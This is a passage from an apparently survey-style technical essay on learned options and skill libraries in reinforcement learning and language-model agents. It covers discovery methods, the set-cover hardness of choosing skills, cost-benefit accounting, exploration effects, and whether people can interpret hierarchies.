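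LOVE's compression objective does not count the length of the skill definitions. Jiang and colleagues rely instead on the tendency of neural networks to find simple solutions, and they leave a direct treatment for future work. The user sets the maximum number of skills, and the method later drops those it hardly uses. *Language-guided Skill Learning with Temporal Variational Inference* (2024) takes the same approach, with a compression term, a cap on the number of skills and a usage threshold. So neither method chooses the number of skills by balancing the length of the definitions against the length of the messages.

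Jiang and colleagues tested LOVE on a 10 × 10 grid where an agent has to pick up objects in a given order. LOVE learned from 2,000 shortest-path demonstrations, each with three objects. A demonstration divides naturally where the agent picks up an object. LOVE found 94% of these boundaries, and 90% of its cuts were correct. Two earlier methods, DDO and VTA, cut after almost every action, so they found nearly all the boundaries, but only 19% of their cuts were correct. Requiring their skills to last at least three steps, as LOVE's did during training, raised this only to 26% and 27%.

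The agents then learned new tasks with the skills added to their primitive actions. When a task had five objects and gave a reward only at the end, LOVE was the only method that achieved high rewards. When there was a reward for each object, DDO with the minimum length also succeeded, but it needed more than eight times as many steps as LOVE. With three objects, this version of DDO learned about as fast as LOVE, although its skills stopped at seemingly random places on the way to an object. Skills can help even when they don't divide a task the way a person would.

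The demonstrations suited compression well because each was a series of efficient trips to objects. Jiang and colleagues warn that with noisier recordings, the skills might include unhelpful habits. The task also matters. *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?* applied LOVE's options to four tasks and measured how much experience the agent needed compared with a flat agent. Incompressibility here measures how little the solutions have in common.

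| Task | Incompressibility | Experience needed, as a share of the flat agent's |
|---|---|---|
| CliffWalking | 0.00 | 0.0007% |
| CompILE2 | 0.15 | 0.023% |
| 8-puzzle | 0.52 | 64% |
| 2 × 2 × 2 Rubik's cube | 0.81 | 73% |

Four tasks are too few to establish a formula, but the ranking fits the theory, and the gain almost disappears on the two puzzles.

### Sub-behaviours inside a sequence model

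LOVE trains its skills from scratch, whereas Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, looked for skills inside models that had already learned to imitate. An autoregressive model, such as a language model, produces a sequence one element at a time, predicting each from those before it. Here the models predicted the next action of expert agents that visited coloured cells in a set order, either by moving on a 7 × 7 grid or by controlling the joints of a simulated four-legged robot. The recordings included no rewards and no labels for the experts' goals.

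Each layer of such a model takes in a list of numbers, called the residual stream, and adds its output to them. Kobayashi and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict from these numbers which goal a grid expert was heading for. The classifiers' accuracy rose from about 30% in the early layers to about 50% halfway through the model, although the model was trained only to predict the next step.

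A second network, the metacontroller, then learned to steer the model towards such goals without labels:

1. Freeze the trained model, so that its weights no longer change.
2. Let an encoder read a whole recording and propose a short code $\tilde z_t$ at each step.
3. Let a switching unit choose a number $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1, which decides how far the new code replaces the old one: $z_t = \beta_t \tilde z_t + (1-\beta_t)\, z_{t-1}$.
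4. Convert the code into a matrix $U_t$ that changes the residual stream $e_t$ partway through the model: $e_t \leftarrow e_t + U_t e_t$.
5. Train the metacontroller to predict the recorded actions, with a penalty on the amount of information in the codes.

The penalty encourages brevity, much as message length does in LOVE. After training, $\beta_t$ stayed near 0 while the expert pursued one goal and jumped to nearly 1 when the expert turned to the next. A code thus acts like an option's policy, and the switching unit like its stopping rule. Switches lined up with goal changes without a direct penalty on switching, such as option-critic's deliberation cost, but only when the model was frozen. When Kobayashi and colleagues trained both networks together, the metacontroller usually switched once at the start and then kept the same code, so a single option covered all the goals.

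For new tasks, a policy that uses only past steps replaced the encoder, which needs future steps as input. Reinforcement learning then trained this policy to choose codes, while the rest of the system stayed fixed. The new grid task required visiting 12 cells in order, twice as many as in the recordings, and gave a reward only at the end. The robot had to visit four cells instead of three.

The imitating model succeeded in about one attempt in a million when it acted at random, one primitive action at a time. GRPO, a standard method for fine-tuning language models with reinforcement learning, failed to learn either task within a million episodes. Choosing codes instead achieved a high median success rate on both tasks across 30 runs. A version that had to choose a new code at every step started well but failed to improve. Options that lasted several steps were essential here, although they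 gave no clear benefit in Liu and Jing's four-rooms experiments.

The experts' tasks were built from separate goals, so there was a clear hierarchy to find, and Kobayashi and colleagues caution that the setting was controlled. Individual codes were also imprecise. Switching the robot to a code for "go to blue" partway through an episode raised its chance of getting there only from 23% to 36%. Because a code is a list of continuous numbers, there is also no finite set of options to count or minimise.

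### Skills written as code or text

Language-model agents can store their sub-behaviours in a form that people can read and count. Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, divides a skill into a description that the model uses to select the skill, instructions for carrying it out, and sometimes an external tool. The instructions can be a program or ordinary text. A program that acts in the environment until it finishes is an option in the usual sense, but a page of advice on editing spreadsheets is not, because the model still has to choose each action.

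*Voyager* (2023) introduced an influential system of this kind for the game Minecraft. As *VoyagerVision* (2025) explains, one language-model agent proposes a task that suits the player's surroundings and inventory, and a second writes JavaScript code for it. A third checks whether the code achieved the task and, if not, gives feedback for another attempt. Successful programs go into a library, where later programs can build on them. *Voyager* describes this library as "ever-growing", so the cycle itself doesn't keep it small.

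More recent systems add skills more selectively. *AlignEvoSkill* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) writes new skills only after failed tasks and keeps the best 20% of them in each round, but it never removes a skill it has kept. *Selm* (2026) also updates and retires skills, and reports better results than methods that refine a single shared document. *SkillZip* (2026) applies the description-length principle to the text of individual skills, which saves space but leaves the number of skills unchanged.

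Wang and colleagues judge a library by its success rate on unseen tasks and do not penalise larger libraries. None of these systems comes with a proof of how much larger its library is than the smallest one that would work.

### Does a larger library hurt?

The most direct drawback of a large library is the amount of text the model has to read. If each description takes 50 tokens, showing 2,000 skills takes 100,000 tokens every time the model chooses. *Toollery* (2026) instead searches the library and shows the model a fixed number of candidates. With ten candidates, each choice takes 500 tokens, regardless of the library's size. The search works like an option's start set, because it leaves out skills that are unlikely to help in the current situation.

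*Graph-of-Skills* (2026) measured the token savings in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Showing Claude Sonnet 4.5 the whole library took about 1.5 million tokens per task and gave a success rate of 89.3%. A search that also used the dependencies between skills took about 27,000 tokens and raised the success rate to 97.9%. But a poor search can lower performance. On SkillsBench, a collection of varied practical tasks, an ordinary similarity search scored 19.3%, compared with 25.0% for showing the whole library.

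Having more skills can also make it harder to choose among them. Li tested libraries of 5 to 200 skills and found that accuracy held steady up to a certain size and then fell sharply, especially when descriptions were similar. Letting the model choose a category first and then a skill reduced the problem. *Skill-Use* (2026) tested libraries of 1, 10, 20 and 30 skills and found an earlier, gentler drop. Most of it came between one skill and ten, mainly because models called no skill at all, and adding more skills after that made little difference.

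The results for large libraries depend on how the agent sees them. In *SkillAlign* (2026), an agent scored 47.9 on ALFWorld when it saw 1,000 skills in full and 72.1 when it saw compressed descriptions. As the library in *SkillOps* (2026) grew from 200 to 2,000 skills, the success rate fell from 42.7% to 35.9% with one search method but rose from 42.7% to 49.0% with another, which used a graph of skills. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of skill libraries, notes that the size at which accuracy drops depends on the quality of the search, the length of the descriptions and how distinct the skills are, and that nobody has shown a general way to remove the drop. *Skill-Use* also always included the right skill, so additions could only distract the model, whereas in practice a larger library is more likely to contain the right skill.

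### When choosing skills is set cover

Suppose we know which skills can each solve a given task on their own, for 1,000 tasks. Finding the smallest library that solves every task is then exactly the set cover problem, with tasks as elements and each skill as the subset of tasks it solves. Greedy selection returns at most about 7.5 times as many skills as necessary. Collecting the data may be harder than choosing the skills, since testing 500 skills on 1,000 tasks takes 500,000 runs, and more if the results vary.

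Set cover does not match the problem if a task needs several skills together. As in Min-Rep, any suitable combination will do, but all its skills must be present, so the logarithmic guarantee no longer applies. In set cover, adding a subset also never uncovers an element, but an extra skill can keep the model from using one it needs.

Wang and colleagues use a version of set cover for a smaller decision, choosing which old skills to write a new one from. A language model labels each skill with the knowledge it contains and each failed task with the knowledge it needs. The algorithm covers as many of the needed labels as possible and, among the sets that do, looks for one with the fewest irrelevant labels. Suppose a task needs PDF extraction and table cleaning. One skill covers both but has four irrelevant labels, while two other skills cover one each and have no irrelevant labels. Ordinary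 set cover would choose the single skill, but this method would choose the other two.

This objective is known as red-blue set cover. Carr and colleagues proved in 2000 that it is much harder to approximate than ordinary set cover, with a bound of the same form as the one for Min-Rep. The worst case doesn't seem to matter much here. Wang and colleagues compared a greedy algorithm with two more elaborate ones, and the agents' scores differed by at most 1.2 points on each of three benchmarks. Removing this selection step lowered scores by 5.6 points on average.

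A set of skills can cover every label and still fail, because a skill may mention PDF extraction but do it badly. *Group of Skills* (2026) reports that its search found every required skill while showing fewer than four per task, but treats this as a check of coverage on development tasks. A separate test is needed to see whether the agent then completes its task.

A proven bound does exist for a neighbouring problem. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) studies how to pick at most $k$ agents for a task. If each added agent helps less as the group grows, greedy selection achieves at least this share of the best possible quality:

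$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\left(1-e^{-\alpha}\right)$$

The curvature $\alpha$ measures how much the agents' contributions overlap. The guarantee is 63% when $\alpha = 1$ and 79% when $\alpha = 0.5$, and it approaches 100% as the overlap disappears. The same mathematics would apply to skills with diminishing returns, but not to two skills that are useless alone and valuable together. The guarantee limits the loss of quality for a given number of skills, not the number of skills needed.

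### Do capable agents still need explicit options?

Some agents now complete long tasks without anyone choosing options for them. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, estimates that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If a model can do two days' work by writing one token at a time, learning a separate set of options may look like wasted effort.

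Yet explicit skills made a large difference in NetHack, a dungeon game that can last tens of thousands of turns. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) gave 14 language models 78 hand-built skills for the game. Each skill was a program, such as "explore" or "fight", that stopped when it finished or when something unexpected happened, such as an injury. The table gives averages for models that received no extra training.

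| Available actions | Progress through the game | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|
| Primitive actions | 0.69% | $4.35 |
| Skills | 1.98% | $0.59 |
| Both | 1.88% | $1.36 |

Skills nearly tripled progress and cut the cost by 86%. When Cupiał and colleagues removed some of the skills, performance generally fell less for agents that also had primitive actions than for agents with only skills, because they could use primitive actions in place of the missing skills. In reinforcement learning with two small models, agents with skills improved their dungeon depth 7.2 times as much as agents with primitive actions. Each agent got the same number of decisions, but one skill can take many game moves, so the agents with skills also saw more of the game.

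The strongest model tested was GPT-5, which is well behind the one METR measured, so newer models may gain less. The study also took the library as given and didn't count the work of writing it. It shows that good options help these models, but not that a method could have discovered them.

The two sets of results are easier to reconcile if we look at what counts as one action. In NetHack, a primitive action may be a single step. An agent working on software can run a test suite with one command, because programmers have already combined thousands of operations into it. Its tools therefore provide a hierarchy, even if its developers never trained it with options. It may also have learned one from human text, which is full of named procedures. METR measures whether the agent succeeds, so we can't infer from its results whether the agent relied on either hierarchy.

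Kobayashi and colleagues give direct evidence that a model can form a hierarchy from next-step prediction alone, though only in small models trained on tasks with an obvious hierarchy. Their results also show why making the hierarchy explicit might still help. The imitating model already contained information about the experts' goals, but ordinary fine-tuning failed on the longer tasks, and the agent learned them only when it could choose among those goals directly. Other researchers build explicit hierarchies into language-model agents from the start. *HiPER* (2026) trains an agent to keep or replace its current subgoal at each step, and *CodeSkill* (2026) extracts several levels of skills from recordings of expert coding agents and refines them with reinforcement learning.

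## Testing whether a learned set is worth its cost

The hand-built skills for NetHack saved $3.76 per game, not counting the work of writing them. If writing them had cost $1,000, the skills would have paid for themselves after 266 games. The same calculation applies to options that an algorithm finds. If discovery costs $C_d$, and solving a task costs $C_0$ without the options and $C_1$ with them, the number of tasks needed to recover the cost is

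$$N = \frac{C_d}{C_0 - C_1}$$

rounded up. If $C_1$ is not smaller than $C_0$, the options never pay for themselves. A fair estimate of the three costs takes five steps:

1. Fix the planner or learner and the unit of cost before looking at any results, because these choices can change which set looks best.
2. Compare with a flat agent that gets the same amount of data and computation. It should also get any other technique that the agent with options uses.
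3. On tasks small enough to enumerate, find the best possible set and measure how far the learned set falls short of it.
4. Count everything that discovery used, including practice, computation, option models and failed runs.
5. Test the options on tasks that played no part in finding them, and report losses as well as gains.

### The corridor as a worked account

Without options, planning in the twelve-state corridor takes 12 passes of 24 evaluations, or 288 in total. With the best two point options, which run to the goal from distances 5 and 9, it takes 4 passes of 26 evaluations, or 104. The options save 184 evaluations each time the agent plans for this goal.

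Suppose discovery takes 288 evaluations, as many as solving the task once. Jinnai and colleagues note that one solution provides enough information to choose the options, if the planner keeps its intermediate results. In the corridor, that solution also provides the option models. The table shows the running totals, with discovery included in the last two columns.

| Tasks solved | Without options | With options, same goal | With options, goal at the other end |
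|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288 | 392 | 600 |
| 2 | 576 | 496 | 912 |
| 3 | 864 | 600 | 1,224 |

By the second task with the same goal, the options have saved at least as much computation as it took to learn them. If the goal moves to the other end of the corridor, both options lead away from it, so planning still takes 12 passes, and each pass has two extra evaluations. The options don't help with a goal anywhere else in the corridor either, because they lead away from it or carry the agent past it.

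Discovering the options could easily take more evaluations. A program that solved the task from scratch for each of the twelve possible starting states would use 3,456, and the options would not save enough evaluations to make up for that until the nineteenth task.

Which set is better also depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose the goal is equally likely to be at either end. The two options above save 184 evaluations when the goal is at one end and add 24 when it is at the other, an average saving of 80. A pair with one option towards each end takes six passes of 26 evaluations for either goal, a saving of 132. But if finding this balanced pair means solving the task for both goals, it takes 576 evaluations instead of 288. The first pair is then better on average for up to five tasks, and the balanced pair for six or more.

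This account still favours options in one respect, because the flat agent has to plan from scratch every time. If it stored its twelve values, it would have nothing to compute when the same goal came up again. Options are useful when tasks differ enough that old values no longer apply but are similar enough that the options still help, as with new goals in the same building.

### Options that slow learning down

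Jong and colleagues showed that a gain from something else can easily be mistaken for a benefit of options. At the time, researchers typically trained newly discovered options with experience replay, in which the agent updates its values again from stored experience. They then compared the result with an agent that used neither options nor replay. Jong and colleagues ran their tests on a four-rooms grid with 104 cells and a goal near the far corner of the bottom-right room, and averaged each result over 50 runs.

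Jong and colleagues added the missing comparison. All their agents learned with single moves for 20 episodes. One agent was then given the four doorways as subgoals and used replay to train an option for each. Another continued without options and used the same number of replay updates on the task itself. Both improved sharply and by the same amount, so the options contributed nothing beyond the replay.

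They also varied when and where agents could use ready-made doorway options:

| Use of options and single moves | Speed of learning |
|---|---|
| Both everywhere from the start | slower than a flat agent |
| Both everywhere, but options only after 20 episodes | same as a flat agent at first, then much faster |
| Both from the start, but no options in the goal's room | faster than a flat agent |
| Only options outside the goal's room, both inside it | slow, for the same reason as in the first row |
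| Only options outside the goal's room, only single moves inside it | faster than a flat agent |

The agent in the first row had the same trouble as the corridor agent with an option back to the far end. Every doorway is at least five steps from the goal, so choosing an option even once undoes the agent's progress. Starting from a doorway, an agent choosing at random picks five primitive actions in a row only about once in 28 attempts, and those actions must also lead to the goal. The agent learned more slowly than it would have without the options, even though the options were correct and it kept all its primitive actions.

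Many learning algorithms avoid random wandering by starting with values that are too high, so that every untried action looks promising. With such starting values, agents with and without options learned equally fast, even when one option led straight to the goal. Before the agent could settle on that option, it had to try each alternative often enough to learn that the alternative was worse.

The agent in the last row of the table learned quickly because it needed single moves in only 24 of the 104 cells, but someone had told it which room contained the goal. Jong and colleagues ask how an agent could discover that the other three rooms need no exploring without first exploring them, which would remove the advantage. They suggest it would have to generalise from earlier tasks, for example by learning to walk straight through empty rooms. A test on a single task cannot measure the benefit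 of such generalisation.

### How much of the gain is exploration?

A four-rooms grid is easy for a flat agent, so hierarchy might matter more on difficult tasks. *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) studied four tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot had to walk through a maze, push an obstacle aside, or push a block to a target. The best hierarchical agent, HIRO, was goal-conditioned and set a new target position every ten steps. In 10 million steps, it did well on these tasks, while ordinary flat agents made almost no progress.

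Such a gap could arise because choosing positions instead of joint movements makes it easier to learn from experience, or because it produces better experience to learn from. To separate these explanations, Nachum and colleagues trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside the hierarchical one, taking 70% of its training data from its own attempts and 30% from the hierarchical agent's. The shadow agent performed about as well as the hierarchy on three tasks and slightly worse on the maze, provided each of its updates used the rewards from several consecutive steps. A flat agent that had only its own experience still performed poorly with such multi-step updates. So most of the benefit came from the experience that the hierarchy collected.

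The shadow agent needs a hierarchical agent to collect part of its data, so it is a diagnostic rather than a fair competitor. Nachum and colleagues therefore also built two flat methods that explore much as a hierarchical agent does. Explore & Exploit trains one policy to earn reward and another to reach random positions, and switches between them at random. Switching Ensemble trains five policies to earn reward and picks one of them at random every few steps. Each method performed nearly as well as the hierarchy on three of the four tasks. Explore & Exploit fell short on pushing a block through a maze, and Switching Ensemble fell short on the task with the obstacle.

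Both methods usually worked better when they kept the same policy for several steps before switching. Acting consistently for a while therefore helps exploration even without a high-level policy. All the agents took 10 million steps in the environment, but they didn't use quite the same amount of computation, because the flat explorers had half as many training steps and Switching Ensemble had five policies to train.

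These results are good evidence about learning one task from scratch, but they cover four related tasks, with five runs per setting, and hierarchies whose high-level actions all lasted a fixed number of steps. Nachum and colleagues did not test whether the low-level skills would help with a later task, where a learned hierarchy is most likely to be worth the effort of learning it.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect more help with exploration than with learning from existing experience. *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?* measures the difficulty of learning from experience as the number of actions times the average length of a shortest solution. Extra skills shorten solutions but lengthen the list of actions. For macro-actions, in deterministic tasks where no action sequence solves two different states, the new difficulty $J_+$ and the old difficulty $J_0$ satisfy

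$$\frac{J_+}{J_0} \;\ge\; \frac{|A_+|\,\log |A_0|}{|A_0|\,\log |A_+|} \times \mathrm{IC}$$

where $|A_0|$ and $|A_+|$ are the numbers of actions before and after adding macro-actions, and IC is the incompressibility of the solutions. The 2 × 2 × 2 Rubik's cube has three actions in this study and an incompressibility of 0.81. One macro-action can therefore reduce the difficulty by at most 15%, two by 8% and three by 1%. With four or more, learning from experience has to become harder, whichever macro-actions they are. The corresponding bound for exploration has no penalty for a longer list of actions. Some tasks even have sets of skills that make exploration easier while making learning from experience harder.

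The experiments in that paper also show why a test should report losses. The averages for learned options recorded "no change" whenever options failed to help, so they could not show any harm. On the CliffWalking grid, the amount of experience an agent needed varied by seven orders of magnitude across sets of macro-actions, depending on where the macro-actions made it drift while exploring. A test should therefore run a discovery method several times and report the results for every set it produces.

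### Gains from a hierarchy that someone supplies

Theory can show when options reduce the cost of learning, provided the agent already has suitable ones. Fruit and Lazaric (2017), in *Exploration-Exploitation in MDPs with Options*, analysed regret, which is the reward that the best policy would have earned in the same time minus the reward that the agent earned while learning. With probability at least $1-\delta$, their algorithm's regret after $n$ decisions is at most of order

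$$\big(D\sqrt{S} + C\big)\,R_{\max}\sqrt{S A n \log(n/\delta)}$$

Here $S$ is the number of states in which options start or end, $A$ is the number of options, and $R_{\max}$ is an upper bound on the reward per step. $D$ is the average travel time between the two states that are hardest to get between, and $C$ depends on how the rewards and durations vary.

Suppose a set of options reduces $S$, the number of states where the agent makes decisions, from 100 to 25, and each option lasts four steps on average, so the agent makes a quarter as many decisions. If nothing else changes, the part of the bound that contains $D$ falls to about one eighth. But if the agent keeps all its primitive actions, it can still make a decision in every state, so $S$ stays at 100. This fits the four-rooms results, where one of the fastest learners was the agent that gave up primitive actions in three of the rooms.

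A smaller upper bound does not by itself prove that the agent learns faster. Fruit and Lazaric also derived a lower bound and described simple cases in which options provably reduce regret by a large amount. They take the options as given, so their analysis doesn't include the effort of finding them.

Wen and colleagues' PEP algorithm (2020) learns policies for separate parts of a task and combines them. It has a regret bound, but it needs the "exit profiles" in advance, which are roughly the values of leaving each part by each exit. Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti (2025) object in *Realizable Abstractions* that an agent is unlikely to know these in practice.

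The paper's own method, RARL, starts from a rough map that groups the states into blocks, such as rooms, and describes how an agent can move between them. The map is valid if the agent can carry out each move on it. For example, if the map shows a likely move from the kitchen to the hall, there must be an option that gets the agent there with high probability and in few steps. The chance of success may depend on which door the agent came in by, so the map also accounts for the previous block.

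RARL learns the necessary options and combines them into a nearly optimal policy, using a number of samples that grows only polynomially. If the map overestimates the reward in some block, RARL corrects it from experience. But RARL cannot change how the map divides the states into blocks, and Cipollone and colleagues do not study how to learn that division. The polynomial guarantee doesn't show an advantage over a flat agent, because flat algorithms also have such guarantees when the number of states is finite. Someone using RARL would still need to compare the two on the same task and count the work of making the map.

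### Does worst-case hardness matter in practice?

If finding options takes more time than they save, it matters little whether the set is the smallest possible. When options do save time overall, a further question is how much larger than necessary a practical method's set tends to be, since finding the smallest set is computationally hard.

One view is that real tasks are much easier than the worst case. Buildings have doors and corridors, and the same stretches of behaviour recur in many tasks. The hardness proof lets an element belong to any combination of subsets, but on a floor plan an option helps cells whose best routes pass through its starting point, and these cells tend to lie together. A simple rule that picks doorways may therefore do well.

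Jinnai and colleagues found some support for this. In the four-rooms environment, they created options that lead to the goal from the four states with the highest betweenness. Planning with these options took almost as few passes as planning with the best possible sets, especially when there were few options. Computing the betweenness options took at most a few minutes.

One objection is that this evidence is too narrow to support a general claim, since it comes from two small grids, each with one goal and at most four options. The comparison also helped the graph methods. For each set size, Jinnai and colleagues tried every subset of the four candidates and reported the best one, so the result for two options is the best of six pairs. Someone who had to choose a pair without testing them all might do worse. Four rooms with four doorways are also about the most favourable setting for a method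 that looks for doorways.

I find the first view more convincing for navigation, but the evidence does not extend to tasks with less regular structure. The Rubik's cube, for example, has little repeated structure to exploit, and the main difficulty there may be that no small set of options helps much, rather than that a good set is hard to find.

How much the hardness matters in practice also depends on how much computation an extra option adds. Suppose a method returns four point options for the corridor, two useful and two useless. Planning takes four passes of 28 evaluations, or 112 in total, compared with 104 for the two useful options alone. A set twice as large as necessary therefore adds only 8% to the computation. If all four options could start anywhere, the two useless ones would add 96 evaluations instead of 8.

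Discovery is more sensitive to the size of the set. If each of the four point options takes 144 evaluations to find, the total is 576, and the savings from using the set make up for that on the fourth task instead of the second. For a robot that needs thousands of attempts to learn each skill, a set twice as large as necessary would waste thousands of attempts.

### A test that could decide it

A useful test would measure how the gap between the sets that practical methods find and the best possible set changes as tasks grow. Trying every set is too slow, but in deterministic tasks with a single goal, choosing point options is a set-cover problem, which integer-programming solvers can often solve exactly even with thousands of elements. If a solver runs out of time, it still returns a lower bound on the size of the smallest set, which shows how large the gap could be.

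The test should include three groups of tasks, each ranging from about 100 to 10,000 states:

- Tasks that people care about, such as warehouse maps, floor plans, game levels and puzzles.
- Versions of these tasks with the same numbers of states and moves but with the connections shuffled, which removes most of the repeated structure.
- Tasks built from set-cover problems that are known to be difficult for greedy algorithms.

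A test could cap planning on each task at a quarter of the passes that a flat planner needs. Each discovery method would have to return a single set that meets the cap, without knowing the best set and without anyone choosing a subset afterwards. Its score would be the size of that set divided by the size of the smallest set that meets the cap.

As the number of states grows from 100 to 10,000, its natural logarithm doubles from 4.6 to 9.2. If the ratio stays near 1 on the realistic tasks while it grows on the difficult ones, worst-case hardness matters little in practice for such realistic tasks. If the ratio also rises steadily on the realistic tasks, the hardness result describes a real obstacle. If the shuffled tasks are as easy as the originals, repeated structure does not explain why the practical methods work.

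Tasks in which actions have random outcomes need a separate test, because choosing options for them is no longer a set cover problem. Researchers could begin with tasks small enough for exhaustive search, including some in which every good set depends on options that help only in combination. It would be useful to know how often real tasks have this property.

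## Whether a learned hierarchy can be understood and controlled

Besides speed, options may offer people a way to understand and correct an agent. A robot's primitive actions may be the forces at its joints, and nobody can tell from a list of these where the robot is going. Klissarov and colleagues hope that people could instead follow an agent through a sequence of meaningful skills, such as "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor", and correct it at the same level. They add that not every hierarchical method produces behaviour that people can interpret.

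To understand and control an agent through its learned hierarchy, a person must be able to predict something about what the agent will do next from the name of the running option. Stopping, removing or restricting an option must also change the agent's behaviour as the person intends.

### What the hardness result means for inspection

Because finding the smallest set of options is NP-hard, a learned set generally comes without a proof that no smaller set would do. An agent may have twelve options when four would have made planning just as fast, and someone who reviews all twelve then reviews three times as many as necessary. For a particular deterministic task, a lower bound or an exact solver may show whether a smaller set would do. The theorem concerns planning time, so this consequence for reviewers is an inference from it.

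The theorem shows that choosing a small set of options is hard, but a given set can be inspected in polynomial time if the states can be listed. A computer can run each option from every state in which it may start, and record where it goes and where it stops. When moves are random, it can find the probabilities by solving a system of linear equations. An option whose policy is a neural network with camera images as input is much harder to check, but so is a flat agent with such a policy, and this difficulty does not come from choosing a small set.

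The smallest set of options may even be harder to understand than a larger one, because a single option can hold several unrelated behaviours, as Jinnai and colleagues showed. Point options avoid this, but they split a routine that a person would call "go to the east doorway" into many pieces. The number of options is therefore a poor measure of how long a set takes to understand.

### There may be no single best decomposition

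If planning in the twelve-state corridor may take at most five passes, the smallest set has two options. Ten different pairs of options that lead to the goal meet this limit. One pair starts at distances 3 and 8, and another at distances 6 and 11. Nothing in the corridor marks any of these places, so a person trying to work out why the agent divides it at distance 8 would find no reason.

In their hardness proof, Jinnai and colleagues swap one option for another without losing the solution, so different sets of options can tie. This seems to imply that a method that optimises planning speed may have no particular decomposition to discover, and that two runs could return equally good sets that a person would describe quite differently.

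The best evidence on the other side comes from psychology. *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy* (Solway, Diuk and colleagues, 2014) defines the best hierarchy for a collection of tasks and tests whether people find it. The paper scores a hierarchy by the probability that an agent choosing all its policies at random would solve every task by the shortest route. A good option raises this probability because the agent has to get the option's policy right only once and can then reuse it.

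Suppose the shortest routes for 20 tasks all cross a room along the same five cells, each of which offers four moves. Without options, the agent needs five correct choices for each task, or 100 in all, and the probability is $4^{-100}$, about 1 in $2^{200}$. Now add two options to the room, one of which crosses it along these cells. Each task then needs one correct choice among six, and the option's own policy needs five correct choices among four. The probability rises to

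$$6^{-20} \times 4^{-5} \approx 2^{-62}$$

A useless option lowers the probability because it adds an alternative to every decision without reducing the number of decisions. Solway and colleagues prove that the best hierarchy by this measure also allows the shortest description of the solutions.

In the navigation experiments, participants learned an imaginary town from the connections between its places, without seeing a map. In the first experiment, the town had ten places with three neighbours each, so no place stood out by its number of connections. The best decomposition split the town in two at a bottleneck.

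| Participants | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Chose a site for a bus stop before making deliveries | After adjusting for chance, they chose the two bottleneck places first 4.4 times as often as the others |
| 10 | Named places on a shortest route, in any order | They tended to name the bottleneck first |
| 21 | Judged whether a place lay on a shortest route | They gave correct answers faster when the place was at the bottleneck |
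| 35 | Solved Towers of Hanoi puzzles with two equally short solutions | 17 more often crossed one boundary between regions instead of two, and 7 did the opposite |

Solway and colleagues conclude that people discover optimal decompositions and plan with them. The optimal decompositions in their study are not always unique either. In the towns used in the second and third experiments, the bottleneck could belong to either half without changing the score. In a grid of rooms, the best division always separated the rooms at the doorways, but sometimes it also set apart a single cell near the middle of a room, depending on which of several equally short routes the analysis used. These ties matter much less than those in the corridor, because every version divides the space at the same doorways.

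The towns also had bottlenecks that almost any theory would pick out. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023) make this objection in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*. They tested 806 people on 30 randomly chosen graphs, many without an obvious bottleneck. In their theory, a good subgoal shortens the search for a route without making the route itself much longer. The best subgoal therefore depends on how the person searches. Planning through a midpoint helps a systematic search, but it slows a random walk, which often reaches the goal without passing the midpoint.

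People's choices of subgoals fitted this theory better than the one by Solway and colleagues, but they fitted betweenness best. In the four-rooms tests by Jinnai and colleagues, options chosen by betweenness came close to the best possible. So in simple navigation, options that speed up planning can lead to places that people think of as subgoals. This gives little reason to expect the same of methods with other aims, such as linking distant corners or making options easy to tell apart.

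### Can people predict an agent from its options?

An option that matches a human concept may still be a weak guide to behaviour. Correa and colleagues asked participants to name a subgoal for journeys, some of which they had already made. When there were several shortest routes, the subgoal was consistent with the route they had taken in 75.4% of cases, compared with 70.5% for a shortest route picked at random. So even people's own subgoals added only a little to what an observer could have predicted from the start and the goal.

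Nigro, Gunes and colleagues (*HiBRIDGE*, 2026) tested directly whether people could predict what a robot would do in group conversations. One version of the robot's software chooses an action in a single step. Another decides in stages, for example whether to address one person or the group, then whether to start a topic or respond, and finally whether to ask, answer or comment. Twenty people watched video clips that paused just before the robot acted, and guessed whom it would address and what kind of remark it would make.

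Participants guessed about as accurately with explanations based on the staged decisions as with flat explanations or none at all. Yet when they saw both explanations side by side, they preferred the staged one in 45 of 80 comparisons and the flat one in 23. They accepted both in seven cases and neither in five. Average satisfaction was slightly higher for the staged explanations (3.59 compared with 3.34), but the difference was not statistically significant. The claim in the paper's abstract that people rated the staged explanations as more helpful is stronger than these ratings support.

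With only 40 guesses for each kind of explanation, the test could have missed a moderate benefit. Nigro and colleagues also suggest that guessing was difficult because several remarks were often plausible. They had designed the hierarchy themselves for a classifier trained on recorded conversations, and the explanations came from simpler decision trees fitted to the classifier's output, so the result is indirect evidence about learned options. It does show that people can prefer an explanation that doesn't help them predict anything, so a study of learned options should measure prediction as well as preference.

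Observers also attribute subgoals to the agents they watch. In *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), people who watched robots learn described them as trying to "locate the medicine" or "move the box to the target zone". The study recorded what observers inferred and did not test options. A flat agent could plausibly prompt the same descriptions, so a convincing account of an agent's subgoals isn't evidence that the agent has any.

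*How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?* (2026) compared two ways of showing language models a recorded procedure. When the instructions were ambiguous, organising the steps under subgoals raised success by 4.7 percentage points over a flat list. In one task, to make a title and a subtitle consistent, the flat list mixed the steps for the two, and the model confused them. On 42 tasks with complete instructions, success was between 85.7% and 88.1% with or without a demonstration. Structure helped when the model lacked information. This may be true of people too, but the study didn't test that.

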